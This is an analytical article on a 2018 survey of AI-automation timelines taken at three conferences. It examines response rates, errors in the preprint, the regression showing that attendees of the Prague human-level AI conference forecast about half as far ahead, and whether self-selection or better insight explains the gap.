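# Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee's Survey of AI Forecasts at Three 2018 Conferences

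## Who was surveyed in 2018, and what were they asked?

In the summer of 2018, Ross Gruetzemacher, David Paradice and Kang Bok Lee asked people at three AI conferences how long it would take before AI could do most of the tasks humans are paid to do. Attendees of the Human-Level AI conference in Prague, which gathered people interested in building machines with general intelligence, expected this to take roughly half as long as attendees of two mainstream conferences in Stockholm did.

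People who work on general intelligence may know something that the rest of the field doesn't, or people who already expect it soon may be more likely to attend the Prague conference. Deciding between these explanations depends a good deal on who answered the survey, and the Prague attendees were a more mixed group than the conference's name implies.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that humans can. Most AI research in 2018 had a narrower aim. The organisers of AGI-18, that year's main AGI conference, complained on its website that most researchers had spent decades on "narrow AI", meaning systems for specific, tightly limited tasks.

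Gruetzemacher and his co-authors define transformative AI as AI that could replace humans in at least 50% of economically useful work. A large enough collection of specialised programs would meet this definition, so it doesn't require a machine with a general mind. The 50% threshold is specific to this survey, and other writers use the term more loosely. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, call the term "poorly defined and often used ambiguously".

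### Stockholm and Prague

The two mainstream meetings were the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). They took place back to back in July 2018 at the same Stockholm convention centre, as parts of a larger federation of AI conferences, and shared a workshop programme.

The ICML and IJCAI audiences overlapped. Gams (2018), in *IJCAI 2018*, an editorial by a researcher who was there, put total attendance across the Stockholm conferences at around 7,000 people, many of whom went to more than one. Gams wrote that a single fee covered everything. ICML's *FAIM Federated Ticket Information* gives narrower terms, under which a ticket to the main ICML conference also admitted its holder to a sister conference on software agents and to some joint workshops, but not to IJCAI's main sessions. Either way, it would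 be hard to separate ICML attendees from IJCAI attendees that summer, and the survey pools them into one ICML/IJCAI group.

Some of the mainstream researchers in Stockholm were also thinking about AGI. Gams counted "real AI" among the major themes and mentioned sessions on general AI. He also wrote that most AI researchers thought general AI was possibly ten years away, but he offered no figures, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the surveys. *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a table that the research group AI Impacts has kept up to date, gives a median date of 2061 from a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at ICML and another machine-learning conference.

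The third meeting was The Joint Multi-Conference on Human-Level Artificial Intelligence (HLAI), held in Prague in late August. The AI researcher Tarek Besold created it by joining three existing conferences, according to *HLAI Conference*, a page by the local host, GoodAI. *Call for Papers for AGI'18, BICA'18, and NeSy'18* (Besold, 2018), which combined the three conferences' calls and went out in February, describes three rather different groups.

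The AGI conference was the one devoted to general intelligence, and its organisers accepted only papers that contributed specifically to AGI. BICA, on biologically inspired cognitive architectures, was for people who design software agents modelled on human or animal minds. Its organisers promised a brainstorming atmosphere and welcomed ambitious ideas "regardless of their immediate practical value or solid empirical justification". NeSy was a workshop on combining neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic AI, which reasons by explicit rules. Its topics included fraud prevention, bioinformatics and software engineering, so a researcher could attend NeSy, and therefore HLAI, without any particular interest in AGI.

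GoodAI, a Prague company that works on AGI, organised the "Future of AI" track and panels on investing in AGI and on the race to build it. Its chief executive, Rosa (2018), described the track in *Reflections on the Human-Level AI Conference 2018* as "aimed at a wider audience", and Technický týdeník, a Czech technology weekly, reported beforehand that the Friday and Saturday sessions were for the general public. Rosa counted over 500 attendees in all. He listed companies including Google DeepMind, Facebook and Microsoft, universities including Cambridge and Harvard, the United Nations, and DARPA, the US military's research agency, among the organisations represented. He also thanked "all the AI enthusiasts" who had come.

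The HLAI group, the survey's respondents from Prague, came from a pool of AGI researchers, researchers in neighbouring fields, policy people and interested outsiders. They were all willing to spend some days on the subject of human-level AI, but they didn't necessarily believe that the methods of 2018 would get there. One safety researcher who spoke on the AI-race panel came away thinking that nearly everyone at the conference agreed that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, still lacked some key ingredients for AGI.

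Rosa, the host, told Czech reporters before the event that AGI was between a few years and a few decades away. One of the organisers told Velinger (2018), in *Prague meeting brings together top researchers in artificial intelligence*, that they were running their own online poll during the conference. That poll is separate from the survey by Gruetzemacher and his co-authors.

### From 406 email addresses to 164 answers

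At each conference the researchers approached attendees at random and asked for an email address. They collected 406 addresses and got 203 responses, 164 of them complete. They also set aside seven respondents as non-experts.

| | ICML/IJCAI | HLAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses collected | 286 | 120 | 406 |
| Complete responses | 119 | 45 | 164 |
| Completion rate from these counts | 41.6% | 37.5% | 40.4% |
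| Completion rate printed in the preprint | 37.5% | 50.6% | – |

The last two rows of the table don't agree, and the mistake is in the printed rates. Stockholm's rate should be 41.6% (119 complete responses from 286 addresses) and Prague's 37.5% (45 from 120), but the preprint gives 37.5% for Stockholm and 50.6% for Prague. Somebody seems to have swapped the labels, though that doesn't explain the 50.6%. The printed rates would also give about 107 complete responses from Stockholm and 61 from Prague, or 168 in total, four more than there were.

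This matters because of non-response bias, which arises when people who answer a survey differ from people who ignore it. If those who expect AGI soon were more likely to respond than sceptics, the answers would make attendees as a whole seem to expect AGI sooner than they did. There is some precedent for this worry. In an earlier set of surveys by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which AI Impacts lists, 65% of those asked at the 2012 AGI conference responded, compared with 29% of a group of top AI researchers.

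By the actual counts, the HLAI attendees in Prague finished the survey slightly less often than the Stockholm attendees, and a difference of four percentage points between groups of this size could easily be chance. The printed rates instead show the same pattern again in 2018, with Prague attendees about a third more likely to finish. The counts don't support the inference that enthusiasm skewed the HLAI forecasts, or that those forecasts deserve more trust because half of the people contacted, by the printed rates, had supplied them.

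Similar completion rates don't rule out non-response bias, though. Of the 120 people in Prague who gave an address, 75 didn't finish the survey, and their views are unknown. If keen people were more likely to answer in Prague, while busy people were more likely to drop out in Stockholm, the comparison would be skewed even if the rates matched.

People could also drop out earlier, by refusing when first approached in a conference hallway, and the preprint does not report how many did. The 40.4% is therefore a share of those who had already agreed to hear more, and the true response rate must be lower unless everyone agreed. AI Impacts leaves the response-rate column blank for this survey. Approaching people at random helps avoid selecting friends, but it yields a random sample only if refusals are random too.

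The Prague sample is also small, with at most 45 respondents from a conference of over 500 people. The Stockholm sample covers a much smaller share of attendees, 119 out of perhaps 7,000, but the precision of a median depends mostly on the number of answers, so the HLAI figures from Prague are less precise.

Setting aside the seven non-experts deals with the most obvious problem with a conference that had a public track, but the remaining Prague respondents weren't necessarily all AGI researchers. For example, someone who came for NeSy and builds fraud detectors is an expert in AI by any fair standard.

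### The questions

The survey measures automation throughout in terms of "human tasks", meaning all the distinct tasks that humans currently do for pay. Respondents first estimated what percentage of these tasks AI could feasibly automate at the time of the survey, then what the percentage would be in five and ten years.

The word "currently" limits the list to tasks that existed in 2018, so new kinds of work that people invent later don't count. "Feasibly" means that a task counts once AI could do it, even if no employer has bought the system. The percentage is of distinct tasks, not of working hours or wages, so on a literal reading, a task that ten million people do every day counts only once. It is unclear whether respondents read the question that literally.

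Respondents next considered five scenarios in two groups, each ordered from least to most demanding. In the three narrow systems scenarios, separate AI systems collectively do 50%, 90% or 99% of human tasks. For example, one program might read medical scans and another translate contracts, with neither able to do the other's job. In the two broadly capable system scenarios, a single algorithm does 90% or 99% of human tasks.

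The 50% narrow scenario roughly matches the paper's threshold for transformative AI, so all five scenarios count as transformative. The 99% broadly capable system is closest to AGI, but it falls slightly short of the usual definition because it covers only paid work.

For each scenario, respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that it had happened, giving fifteen numbers per person. If someone answered 10, 30 and 80 years, their median forecast would be 30 years and their forecast range, which the study uses as its measure of uncertainty, would be the 70 years between the first and last numbers. Asking for three numbers is better than asking for one date because two people with the same median can differ greatly in how certain they are.

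The survey asked for a number of years, which is awkward for people who think a scenario will never happen. The researchers treated any answer above 5,000 years as "never". Such answers would distort an average, since a single answer of a million years would outweigh all the others. They affect a median much less, because each "never" counts as just one more late answer.

None of these scenarios uses the term AGI. Leaving it out was sensible for a survey that compares an AGI crowd with a general one, because people mean different things by "AGI" and "human-level AI". AI Impacts collected the wordings from earlier surveys. One asked about passing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Another asked about AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, and a third about machines that could do most human professions as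 well as a typical person. If the 2018 survey had asked when AGI would arrive, people in Prague might have given earlier dates because they had an easier machine in mind. Counting tasks reduces this risk, but two respondents can still disagree about what it takes to "do" a lawyer's or a nurse's task.

The task wording also lets the survey separate how much AI can do from whether one system does it all, which the term "AGI" combines. Someone could expect narrow systems to cover 99% of paid tasks in a few decades but expect a single algorithm to reach that level much later or never.

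The researchers also asked calibration questions, which test whether people's confidence matches how often they are right. They recorded respondents' region, occupational role and gender, among other details, but the sample included only seven women, too few to say much about. Two questions were about computing power. One concerned the steep rise in computing power behind the largest AI training runs, which Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI had described. Respondents' pooled estimate was a better than 75% chance that this trend would last another ten years. Asked to imagine unlimited computing power, 51.2% of respondents thought that progress in AI research would speed up by 100% or more.

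### Preprint and journal article

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee posted a preprint of the survey in January 2019 and revised it in July. The journal version, *Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (2020), appeared in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. The survey was also part of Gruetzemacher's doctoral dissertation at Auburn University, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2020), which used several techniques, including interviews and an analysis of publication data.

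The main numbers are nearly the same in both versions. In the preprint, respondents' median estimate was that AI could already automate 21.5% of human tasks, which the journal abstract rounds to 22%. Both versions give pooled medians of 40% in five years and 60% in ten, and even odds that AI will be able to do 90% of tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50.

The framing changed more between the preprint and the article. The respondents went from "experts" to "practitioners", and the subject went from transformative AI to labour displacement. "Practitioners" better suits people recruited in the halls of three conferences, one of which was marketed partly to the public. "Labour displacement" is less apt because it sounds like a forecast of lost jobs. The respondents were estimating what AI would be able to do, and the preprint states outright that the study was not designed to support conclusions about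 economic impact.

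## How much earlier were the HLAI group's forecasts?

The HLAI group expected AI that can do 90% or 99% of human tasks in about half the time that comparable ICML/IJCAI respondents did. For 50% of tasks, the HLAI group's predicted time was about 30% shorter, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures come from a regression, because the preprint pools all respondents in nearly all the forecasts it reports and compares the two groups' forecasts directly only in a plot of one scenario.

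### The pooled forecasts

The median estimates were that 21.5% of human tasks could be automated in 2018, 40% in five years and 60% in ten. Answers varied enormously, covering the whole range of possible percentages, and Gruetzemacher and his co-authors wrote in the preprint that this gave the answers "minimal value for quantitative forecasting".

The median forecasts for the five scenarios, in years from the time of the survey, were as follows.

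| Scenario | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow systems, 50% of tasks | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| Narrow systems, 90% of tasks | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| Broadly capable system, 90% of tasks | 15 | 32.5 | 60 |
| Narrow systems, 99% of tasks | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| Broadly capable system, 99% of tasks | 30 | 50 | 100 |

Respondents expected the last few percent of tasks to take a long time. For narrow systems, the median forecast doubles from 25 years for 90% of tasks to 50 years for 99%. Requiring a single algorithm to do everything adds only 7.5 years at the 90% level and nothing at 99%.

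One of these numbers is different in the journal version. Its abstract gives a median forecast of 15 years for a 10% chance of systems that can do 99% of tasks, while the preprint gives 25 years for narrow systems and 30 for a broadly capable one. The 15 may have been read from the wrong column, since the preprint has that figure for a broadly capable system that does 90% of tasks. A reanalysis could also have changed the figure, but it would be odd for that to move one forecast by at least ten years and leave the abstract's other numbers unchanged. The preprint's 25 and 30 are probably the safer figures.

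The mean forecasts were much longer than the medians. For the 99% broadly capable system, the mean was 106 years, about twice the median, because a few people gave very distant dates. The means are also inconsistent. For 90% of tasks, the mean was 65 years for narrow systems and 61 for a single broadly capable one, although such a system would also meet the narrow scenario.

Fifteen of the 164 people who completed the survey gave at least one answer that counted as "never". All fifteen did so for both 99% scenarios, but only five did for the 50% scenario. The researchers dropped these answers instead of counting them as very late forecasts, so the pooled medians are somewhat too early, especially for 99% of tasks. The researchers don't say in the preprint which conferences the fifteen attended. If most were in Stockholm, the true gap between the groups is larger than reported.

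### From three answers to a curve

The researchers also combined the forecasts into curves that give the probability of each scenario year by year. They first fitted a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail towards later dates, to each respondent's 10%, 50% and 90% points. They chose the two parameters that brought the curve closest to those points, measured by least squares. For each year, they then took the median probability across the respondents' curves.

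A curve with two parameters can pass through two points, but usually not through three. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined this problem in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a larger survey of AI researchers that also used gamma distributions. In one of the worst fits, a respondent had given an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave a probability of 99.98%. These errors mostly cancelled out, and more flexible curves barely changed the combined results.

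The method of combining the curves mattered more. Adamczewski found that taking the median produces a more confident forecast than averaging the probabilities, with lower chances in the early years and higher ones later. The pooled curves from the 2018 survey therefore look more certain than averaged curves would.

None of this affects the comparison between the conferences, because the regression uses the numbers that respondents typed in.

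### The gap between the conferences

Comparing the two groups' medians directly could be misleading. If founders expected faster progress than academics, and more founders went to Prague, the HLAI group would look optimistic for reasons unrelated to the conference. The researchers therefore used a regression, which estimates how forecasts vary with one characteristic while holding the others fixed. They included conference, gender, region of residence and six occupational roles: graduate student, academic, researcher, engineer, executive and founder.

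For each scenario, the researchers used these characteristics to predict the logarithms of the median forecast and the forecast range. They used seemingly unrelated regressions, which fit several equations together and allow for the possibility that people whose answers are unexpectedly high in one equation are also unexpectedly high in another. Because both equations have the same predictors, the coefficients should match those from fitting each equation separately, and they can be read like those of any ordinary regression.

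Logarithms suit this kind of data because a ten-year difference is large for someone forecasting 10 years ahead and trivial for someone forecasting 200. For the 99% broadly capable system, the HLAI coefficient is -0.774, so the logarithm of an HLAI respondent's forecast was on average 0.774 lower than that of an ICML/IJCAI respondent with the same role, region and gender. A difference in logarithms corresponds to a ratio in years, here exp(-0.774), or about 0.46. A 50-year forecast from an ICML/IJCAI respondent would then correspond to one of about 23 years from a similar HLAI respondent.

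The table below does the same for all five scenarios. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the conference had no effect. The last column applies each ratio to the pooled median.

| Scenario | HLAI coefficient | p-value | Ratio | Pooled median, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, 50% | -0.378 | 0.061 | 0.69 | 10 → 7 years |
| Narrow, 90% | -0.676 | 0.002 | 0.51 | 25 → 13 years |
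| Broadly capable, 90% | -0.687 | below 0.001 | 0.50 | 32.5 → 16 years |
| Narrow, 99% | -0.624 | 0.002 | 0.54 | 50 → 27 years |
| Broadly capable, 99% | -0.774 | below 0.001 | 0.46 | 50 → 23 years |

The ratios and years are calculated from the preprint's coefficients, and the years are only illustrative. The pooled medians include the HLAI group's answers, so the ICML/IJCAI group's own medians were probably somewhat later.

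The conversion also assumes natural logarithms. The preprint doesn't specify the base, but the researchers ran the analysis in R, a statistical programming language where "log" means the natural logarithm by default. The journal version supports this reading. It gives the HLAI group's median forecast for 90% of tasks as 15 years, compared with 25 years for the whole sample. With natural logarithms, the regression implies about 13 years for narrow systems and 16 for a broadly capable one. Base-10 logarithms would give five and seven years, which are much too short to match the reported median of 15.

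Conference was the only characteristic that clearly mattered. Of the ten HLAI coefficients (two for each scenario), nine have p-values below 0.05. Of the 90 coefficients for the other characteristics, only four have p-values that low, about what one would expect from chance alone. Two of the four suggest that people living in Europe and North America gave much shorter forecasts for narrow systems doing 99% of tasks than the comparison group did. But that group combines people from Africa, South America, Oceania and unknown regions, so it is hard to conclude much from the difference.

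The survey's pooled results don't show this gap. AI Impacts lists one set of dates for the survey, with a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2046, 50% by 2074 and 90% by 2117. These dates match the combined curve for the 99% broadly capable system, which reaches 50% after 56 years. No other survey in the table has a later 50% date. Multiplying the 56 years by 0.46 gives about 26, which would put the HLAI group's own 50% date around 2044.

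### Was the HLAI group less uncertain?

The preprint's abstract describes the HLAI group's forecasts as having "less uncertainty", and the journal version calls them "more precise". Both descriptions are based on the forecast range, which was shorter for the HLAI group in every scenario.

But people who expect something sooner usually give a shorter range in years, even if they are no more certain. Someone who expects a journey to take ten minutes might allow two minutes either way, while someone who expects it to take ten hours might allow two hours. The second margin is sixty times as long, but both are 20% of the expected time.

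A fairer test is whether the HLAI group's ranges were short relative to their median forecasts. The two coefficients allow a rough check, because they should be equal if the range shrank by the same proportion as the forecast.

| Scenario | Coefficient on median forecast | Coefficient on range | p-value for range | Range relative to median (ICML/IJCAI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, 50% | -0.378 | -0.527 | 0.043 | 0.86 |
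| Narrow, 90% | -0.676 | -0.855 | 0.001 | 0.84 |
| Broadly capable, 90% | -0.687 | -0.705 | 0.004 | 0.98 |
| Narrow, 99% | -0.624 | -0.624 | 0.019 | 1.00 |
| Broadly capable, 99% | -0.774 | -0.758 | 0.005 | 1.02 |

The last column is calculated from the published table, and the researchers did not report this comparison. Relative uncertainty was almost identical in the two groups for three of the five scenarios, including both scenarios about a broadly capable system.

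The pooled medians for the 99% broadly capable system are 30, 50 and 100 years, so the range is 70 years, or 1.4 times the middle forecast. Applying the HLAI coefficients shortens both by about the same proportion, to a middle forecast of 23 years and a range of 33 years, so the ratio is still 1.4.

The HLAI group may have been slightly more certain about when narrow systems would do 50% or 90% of tasks. Its ranges there were about 15% shorter than its earlier predicted dates would explain. The preprint doesn't test whether the two coefficients differ from each other, so it is unclear whether even this difference is real.

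So the finding about uncertainty mostly repeats the finding about earlier dates. It shouldn't count as separate evidence that the HLAI group was more confident, whether from knowledge or from enthusiasm.

### How firm is the gap?

The central estimate of "about half" is very uncertain because the analysis included at most 45 HLAI respondents. For narrow systems doing 90% of tasks, the p-values imply a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of roughly 0.33 to 0.78. A 25-year forecast in Stockholm could thus correspond to anything from 8 to 19 years in Prague. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, but the estimate is too imprecise to show whether the gap is closer to a quarter or two thirds.

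The gap is also small next to the disagreement within each group. All the characteristics in the regression together account for between 5.6% and 16.3% of the variation in the logged forecasts and ranges. If one person were picked at random from each group, the HLAI respondent would have the later forecast for the 99% broadly capable system about three times in ten. This is a rough estimate from the p-values, and it assumes that the logged forecasts follow a bell curve.

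The preprint reports the same share of explained variation, to four decimal places, for the two 99% scenarios, even though their coefficients differ. This looks like a copying error. One of the five scenarios, which the preprint doesn't name, also showed signs of unequal scatter, meaning that forecasts were more spread out for some kinds of respondent than for others. Unequal scatter can make p-values misleading, but the results for 90% and 99% of tasks are consistent enough that a problem in one scenario wouldn't overturn them.

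The regression also pools the respondents on each side, so it would not show whether ICML attendees gave much later forecasts than IJCAI attendees. It cannot separate AGI researchers in Prague from people who came for one of the neighbouring subjects, which matters if the AGI researchers produced the gap.

The result for 50% of tasks is the weakest, with a p-value of 0.061. In the preprint's abstract, Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that the conference people attended had a statistically significant effect on all the forecasts, but they count any p-value below 0.1 as significant. The more usual threshold of 0.05 would exclude this result. They are more cautious in the journal version's abstract, where they say that the groups had similar forecasts for "this decade" and that the HLAI attendees' forecasts were significantly shorter for the more extreme scenarios.

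"Similar" may overstate the groups' agreement. The confidence interval for the ratio in the 50% scenario runs from about 0.46 to 1.02, so the HLAI group's forecasts could have been half as long here as well. The preprint reports no comparison of the groups' estimates for five and ten years ahead, which would be a more direct test. The disagreement about the near future was at least small in years, at about three years on a 10-year forecast, compared with 27 on a 50-year forecast for the most demanding scenario.

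## Does self-selection or better insight explain the gap?

Gruetzemacher and his co-authors do not explain why the HLAI group expected AI to advance so much faster. Neither version of the preprint discusses self-selection by people who already expected AGI soon. The abstract of Gruetzemacher's dissertation has no explanation either.

In the preprint, the researchers suggest that experts on narrow systems might forecast extreme scenarios without imagining AI that speeds up AI research, a state-funded effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, or a sudden change in the cost of computing. They don't apply this idea to the differences between conferences. But if attendees in Prague imagined such developments more readily, they would forecast shorter timelines, particularly for the more demanding scenarios, where the gap was clearest. They wouldn't necessarily be better informed, because the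 acceleration they imagined might never happen.

Leaving the gap unexplained is awkward by the researchers' own standard, since they write in their introduction that a pooled expert forecast is "actionable" only if the experts' forecasts converge. When two groups disagree this much, anyone using the survey has to decide how much weight to give each, and that depends on why they differ.

### Three explanations for an earlier gap

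Katja Grace had already tried to explain a similar gap in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (2015). In public predictions collected by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies risks from advanced AI, AGI researchers also expected human-level AI much earlier than other AI researchers did.

She thought selection almost certainly played some part. AI researchers who think human-level AI is near have more reason to go into AGI research than those who think it is a century off. AGI researchers would then give earlier dates than other AI researchers even if everyone in AI were reasonable and equally well informed.

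Expertise could have the same effect. Perhaps human-level AI is close, and AGI researchers can tell from their work, while the evidence takes time to reach everyone else. Other AI researchers would have seen some of it, so their forecasts would fall between those of AGI researchers and the public.

Grace's remaining explanation was the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take. People working on AGI would therefore underestimate how long AGI will take.

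If AGI researchers have better information, other people should move their own forecasts towards the researchers'. Selection and the planning fallacy are both reasons to discount the researchers' forecasts. Correcting for the planning fallacy might mean multiplying every forecast by some factor, while correcting for selection means adding the missing sceptics to the sample.

Grace then considered whether the shape of the predictions could reveal the cause. For each group, she plotted a curve of the share who expected human-level AI by each date. The planning fallacy might shrink all the waiting times by the same fraction, such as half. Selection would make the AGI researchers' curve look like the early part of the general curve, or like the general curve with extra weight on early dates. Expertise might rule out some dates among well-informed people, or narrow the range of their predictions.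 She concluded that all of these would produce similar graphs and roughly fit her data, so the shapes couldn't identify the cause.

### How large could a selection effect be?

AI Impacts developed the selection argument further by modelling a person's forecast as depending partly on knowledge of AI and partly on other things, such as general optimism and how the person understands the history of technology. If optimism also influences who enters the field, experts will expect AI sooner than randomly chosen people would after learning the same facts. The argument applies only to forecasts that rest on personal judgement, which is the kind the 2018 survey asked for.

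In the predictions Grace had studied, AGI researchers' forecasts were about two decades earlier than those of other AI researchers. Selection probably makes their forecasts too early by no more than that, because the other biases that might contribute, such as wishful thinking and the planning fallacy, also favour early dates.

This upper limit may not hold because, as AI Impacts acknowledges, expertise could push forecasts in either direction. If working on AGI taught people how hard it was and added ten years to their forecasts, selection would have to subtract thirty years to leave a gap of twenty. AI Impacts also concedes that expertise is hard to rule out as the reason for the gap, so the bias could be much smaller than two decades or absent.

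The selection argument has become a standard caution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may over-represent optimistic researchers, but it cites AI Impacts for this, so it adds no independent evidence.

Non-response bias is a form of selection too. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, wrote that AGI researchers "might be expected to be predisposed" to early dates, and cited their high response rate in the Oxford surveys of 2012 and 2013. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI, refused to take part in those surveys and told the organisers, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire."

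For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, their report on the Oxford surveys, Müller and Bostrom (2016) tried to find out whether other non-respondents felt the same way. They picked 28 at random, 11 from a conference on the philosophy of AI and 17 from a list of the most-cited AI researchers, and pressed them by email to reply, but only three did. The two most-cited researchers among them gave earlier dates than was typical for their group, and the third gave a date earlier than the group's mean but later than its median. These answers don't support the idea that non-respondents are sceptics, but three are too few to be strong evidence. Müller and Bostrom also left out the AGI conference because they thought its participants were "already biased in the opposite direction", an assumption their follow-up could not test.

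Self-selection in the 2018 survey may have come more from who attended each conference than from who chose to answer. Completion rates were similar in Stockholm and Prague, but a machine-learning researcher who thought AGI was centuries away had good professional reasons to attend ICML in Stockholm and very few to attend HLAI in Prague. The outsiders at HLAI were also self-selected, because even without a career in AGI they were interested enough to spend several days hearing about it.

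A selected group biases a pooled forecast only if it supplies more than its share of the answers, as AI Impacts points out. The HLAI group did so, supplying 27% of the complete responses although the Prague conference had only about 7% of the combined attendance. Weighting the groups by attendance would lengthen the pooled forecast for the 99% broadly capable system from 50 years to nearly 60. This is a rough calculation from the regression, and conference attendance may not reflect the make-up of the field.

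### The explanations applied to the 2018 forecasts

Grace expected the planning fallacy to produce a proportional cut like the one in the HLAI group's forecasts, and she used halving as her example. But selection can easily produce such a cut too.

Suppose that AI researchers' forecasts for the 99% broadly capable system centre on 50 years, and that the logarithms of the forecasts follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1. About two thirds of researchers would then give forecasts between 18 and 136 years. Now suppose that a conference attracts only people whose forecasts are below the median. The average of the lower half of a bell curve is about 0.8 standard deviations below its centre, so the attendees' geometric mean, which is the average taken on logarithms, would be

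50 × exp(−0.8) ≈ 22.5 years.

The regression implies about 23 years for the HLAI group. In this example, the attendees know nothing the others don't, and none of them has changed their mind.

The assumed spread is reasonable. In a lognormal distribution, the mean is exp(σ²/2) times the median, where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms. The survey's pooled mean was 106 years and its median was 50, which gives a σ of about 1.2. With that much disagreement, less strict selection would be enough to produce the observed gap, since a conference would only have to lose the most sceptical 40% of researchers.

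Conferences don't turn people away for having long timelines, so it is more realistic to assume that interest in attending declines gradually as forecasts get longer. Suppose σ is 1.2 and the chance of attending halves each time the forecast quadruples, so that someone who expects AGI in 20 years is twice as likely to attend as someone who expects it in 80. The attendees' forecasts will then be a little under half as long as everyone else's. That is a fairly mild preference for a conference on human-level AI. Under these assumptions, forecasts are also shortened by the same proportion from the most optimistic attendee to the most sceptical, which exactly matches the pattern that Grace associated with the planning fallacy.

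A better-informed group could produce the same result. If people in Prague had started with the same opinions as people in Stockholm, but had then seen research that justified cutting a 50-year forecast to 23 years, the regression would give a coefficient of about −0.78, close to the published −0.774. The researchers controlled for role, region and gender, but none of these shows what people believed before they became interested in AGI. Comparing people's forecasts from before and after they entered the field would help separate the two explanations, because selection would already be visible in the earlier forecasts.

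Relative to their median forecasts, the HLAI respondents' ranges for a broadly capable system were no narrower than those of the ICML/IJCAI respondents. This is weak evidence against better insight, since we might expect better-informed people to be more certain, though information can change an estimate without making it more precise.

Less disagreement within a group, which is what Grace meant by a narrower band, wouldn't distinguish self-selection from better insight either. In the example where only people below the median attend, the spread of the logarithms of the forecasts falls by about 40%, so a strongly selected group can look like a well-informed one that has reached a consensus.

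The planning fallacy has a different problem: it applies only to people with a project, and some of the HLAI group probably weren't building AGI. If half of the group were AGI builders and the other half gave the same forecasts as people in Stockholm, the builders' forecasts for the 99% broadly capable system would have to be only about a fifth as long as the Stockholm ones to produce the overall gap. The same arithmetic applies to better insight if only the AGI researchers had it. Selection on attendance can more easily explain the gap in a mixed group, because it affects everyone who chose to come.

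If the planning fallacy contributes to the gap, the gap should also be larger for a single broadly capable system, which AGI researchers are trying to build, than for collections of narrow systems built by other people. The regression shows this difference only at 99% of tasks, and it is too small to mean much. The comparison is also imperfect, because someone too optimistic about a broadly capable system would have to give an early date for the narrow scenario as well.

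Selection therefore needs the fewest special assumptions, and it would be surprising if it had played no part. But the people it brought together may also have real knowledge. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, makes a similar point about the leaders of AI companies in its review of forecasts, *Shrinking AGI timelines*. They are obviously selected to be bullish, and they want to raise money, but they also see the next generation of systems before anyone else. The review therefore expects somewhat slower progress than they predict, without dismissing their views. It is harder to decide how much to adjust the HLAI group's forecasts, because few of its members can have had that kind of access.

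### Naive calibration

The researchers made one attempt to check the quality of the forecasts. They asked four calibration questions about nearer-term events, but set these aside in the first version of the preprint because some answers weren't known yet. In the revised version, they used a substitute they called "naive calibration", which didn't depend on knowing the answers.

The researchers flagged anyone who gave a probability of 0% or 100% to any of the near-term questions, reasoning that such certainty is rarely justified. Of the 157 respondents left after the non-experts were removed, 41 had done this, about one in four. The researchers then repeated the regression, taking this measure into account.

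The HLAI coefficients shrank slightly but stayed negative, so the HLAI group still expected every scenario sooner. The researchers write that the p-values fell, which would mean stronger evidence for the gap, but in their tables the HLAI p-values generally rose. They called the results inconclusive, which seems fair, though the check makes it unlikely that a few extremely overconfident people in Prague caused the whole gap.

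However, this measure can't assess insight about AGI. Extreme answers are only one kind of bad forecasting. A respondent who answered 1% or 99% to every question would pass, as would one who knew nothing about AI and answered 50% to everything. The measure can also count against respondents who are right, since some events that people rule out completely don't happen.

Even a perfect score on near-term questions would be weak evidence that a forecast several decades ahead is accurate. Judging how well a team is doing at a video game takes a different skill from predicting how long it will take to automate 99% of paid work, and nobody has had the chance to practise the second skill and learn from the results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes this point about experts in general, whose calibration is hard to judge because they necessarily lack a track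 record on AGI.

### Can the calibration questions be scored now?

Two of the four questions were about self-driving cars. One was about level 4 cars, which drive without human help but only in certain places or conditions, and the other was about level 5 cars, which could drive anywhere a person can. Another question was about milestones for the AI company DeepMind. The fourth was about either Dota 2, a video game played by teams of five, or deepfakes (realistic fake footage made with AI) in an election.

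The deepfake question is the easiest to score. Hwang wrote in *Don't Worry About Deepfakes. Worry About Why People Fall for Them* (December 2018) that deepfakes had not appeared in the US midterm elections, despite widespread fears. Respondents who gave a low probability therefore did well, including any who answered 0% and so failed the naive calibration check.

The Dota 2 question is less straightforward because the answer changed within a year:

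| Date | Opponents of OpenAI's system | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | A team with four members who had played professionally | Won a best-of-three match |
| Late August 2018 | Top players at The International, a tournament in Vancouver | Lost both games |
| April 2019 | The world champions, OG | Won two games in a row |

The early win was against strong but not top-level opposition (OpenAI, 2018). The losses came less than three weeks later, although the system had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game (OpenAI, *The International 2018*, 2018). By the following spring, the system had beaten the world champions (OpenAI, 2019). A forecaster who had given it a 90% chance of beating top professionals would score badly if the deadline was August 2018 and very well if it was mid-2019. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee don't give the deadline in the preprint.

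The tournament's timing may also explain why this question had two versions. The Stockholm conferences ended a month before the Vancouver games, but the Prague conference took place in the same week as the games, so anyone who took the survey after Prague could have looked up the result. If the researchers switched to deepfakes for that reason, the two groups answered different questions, and their scores wouldn't be directly comparable.

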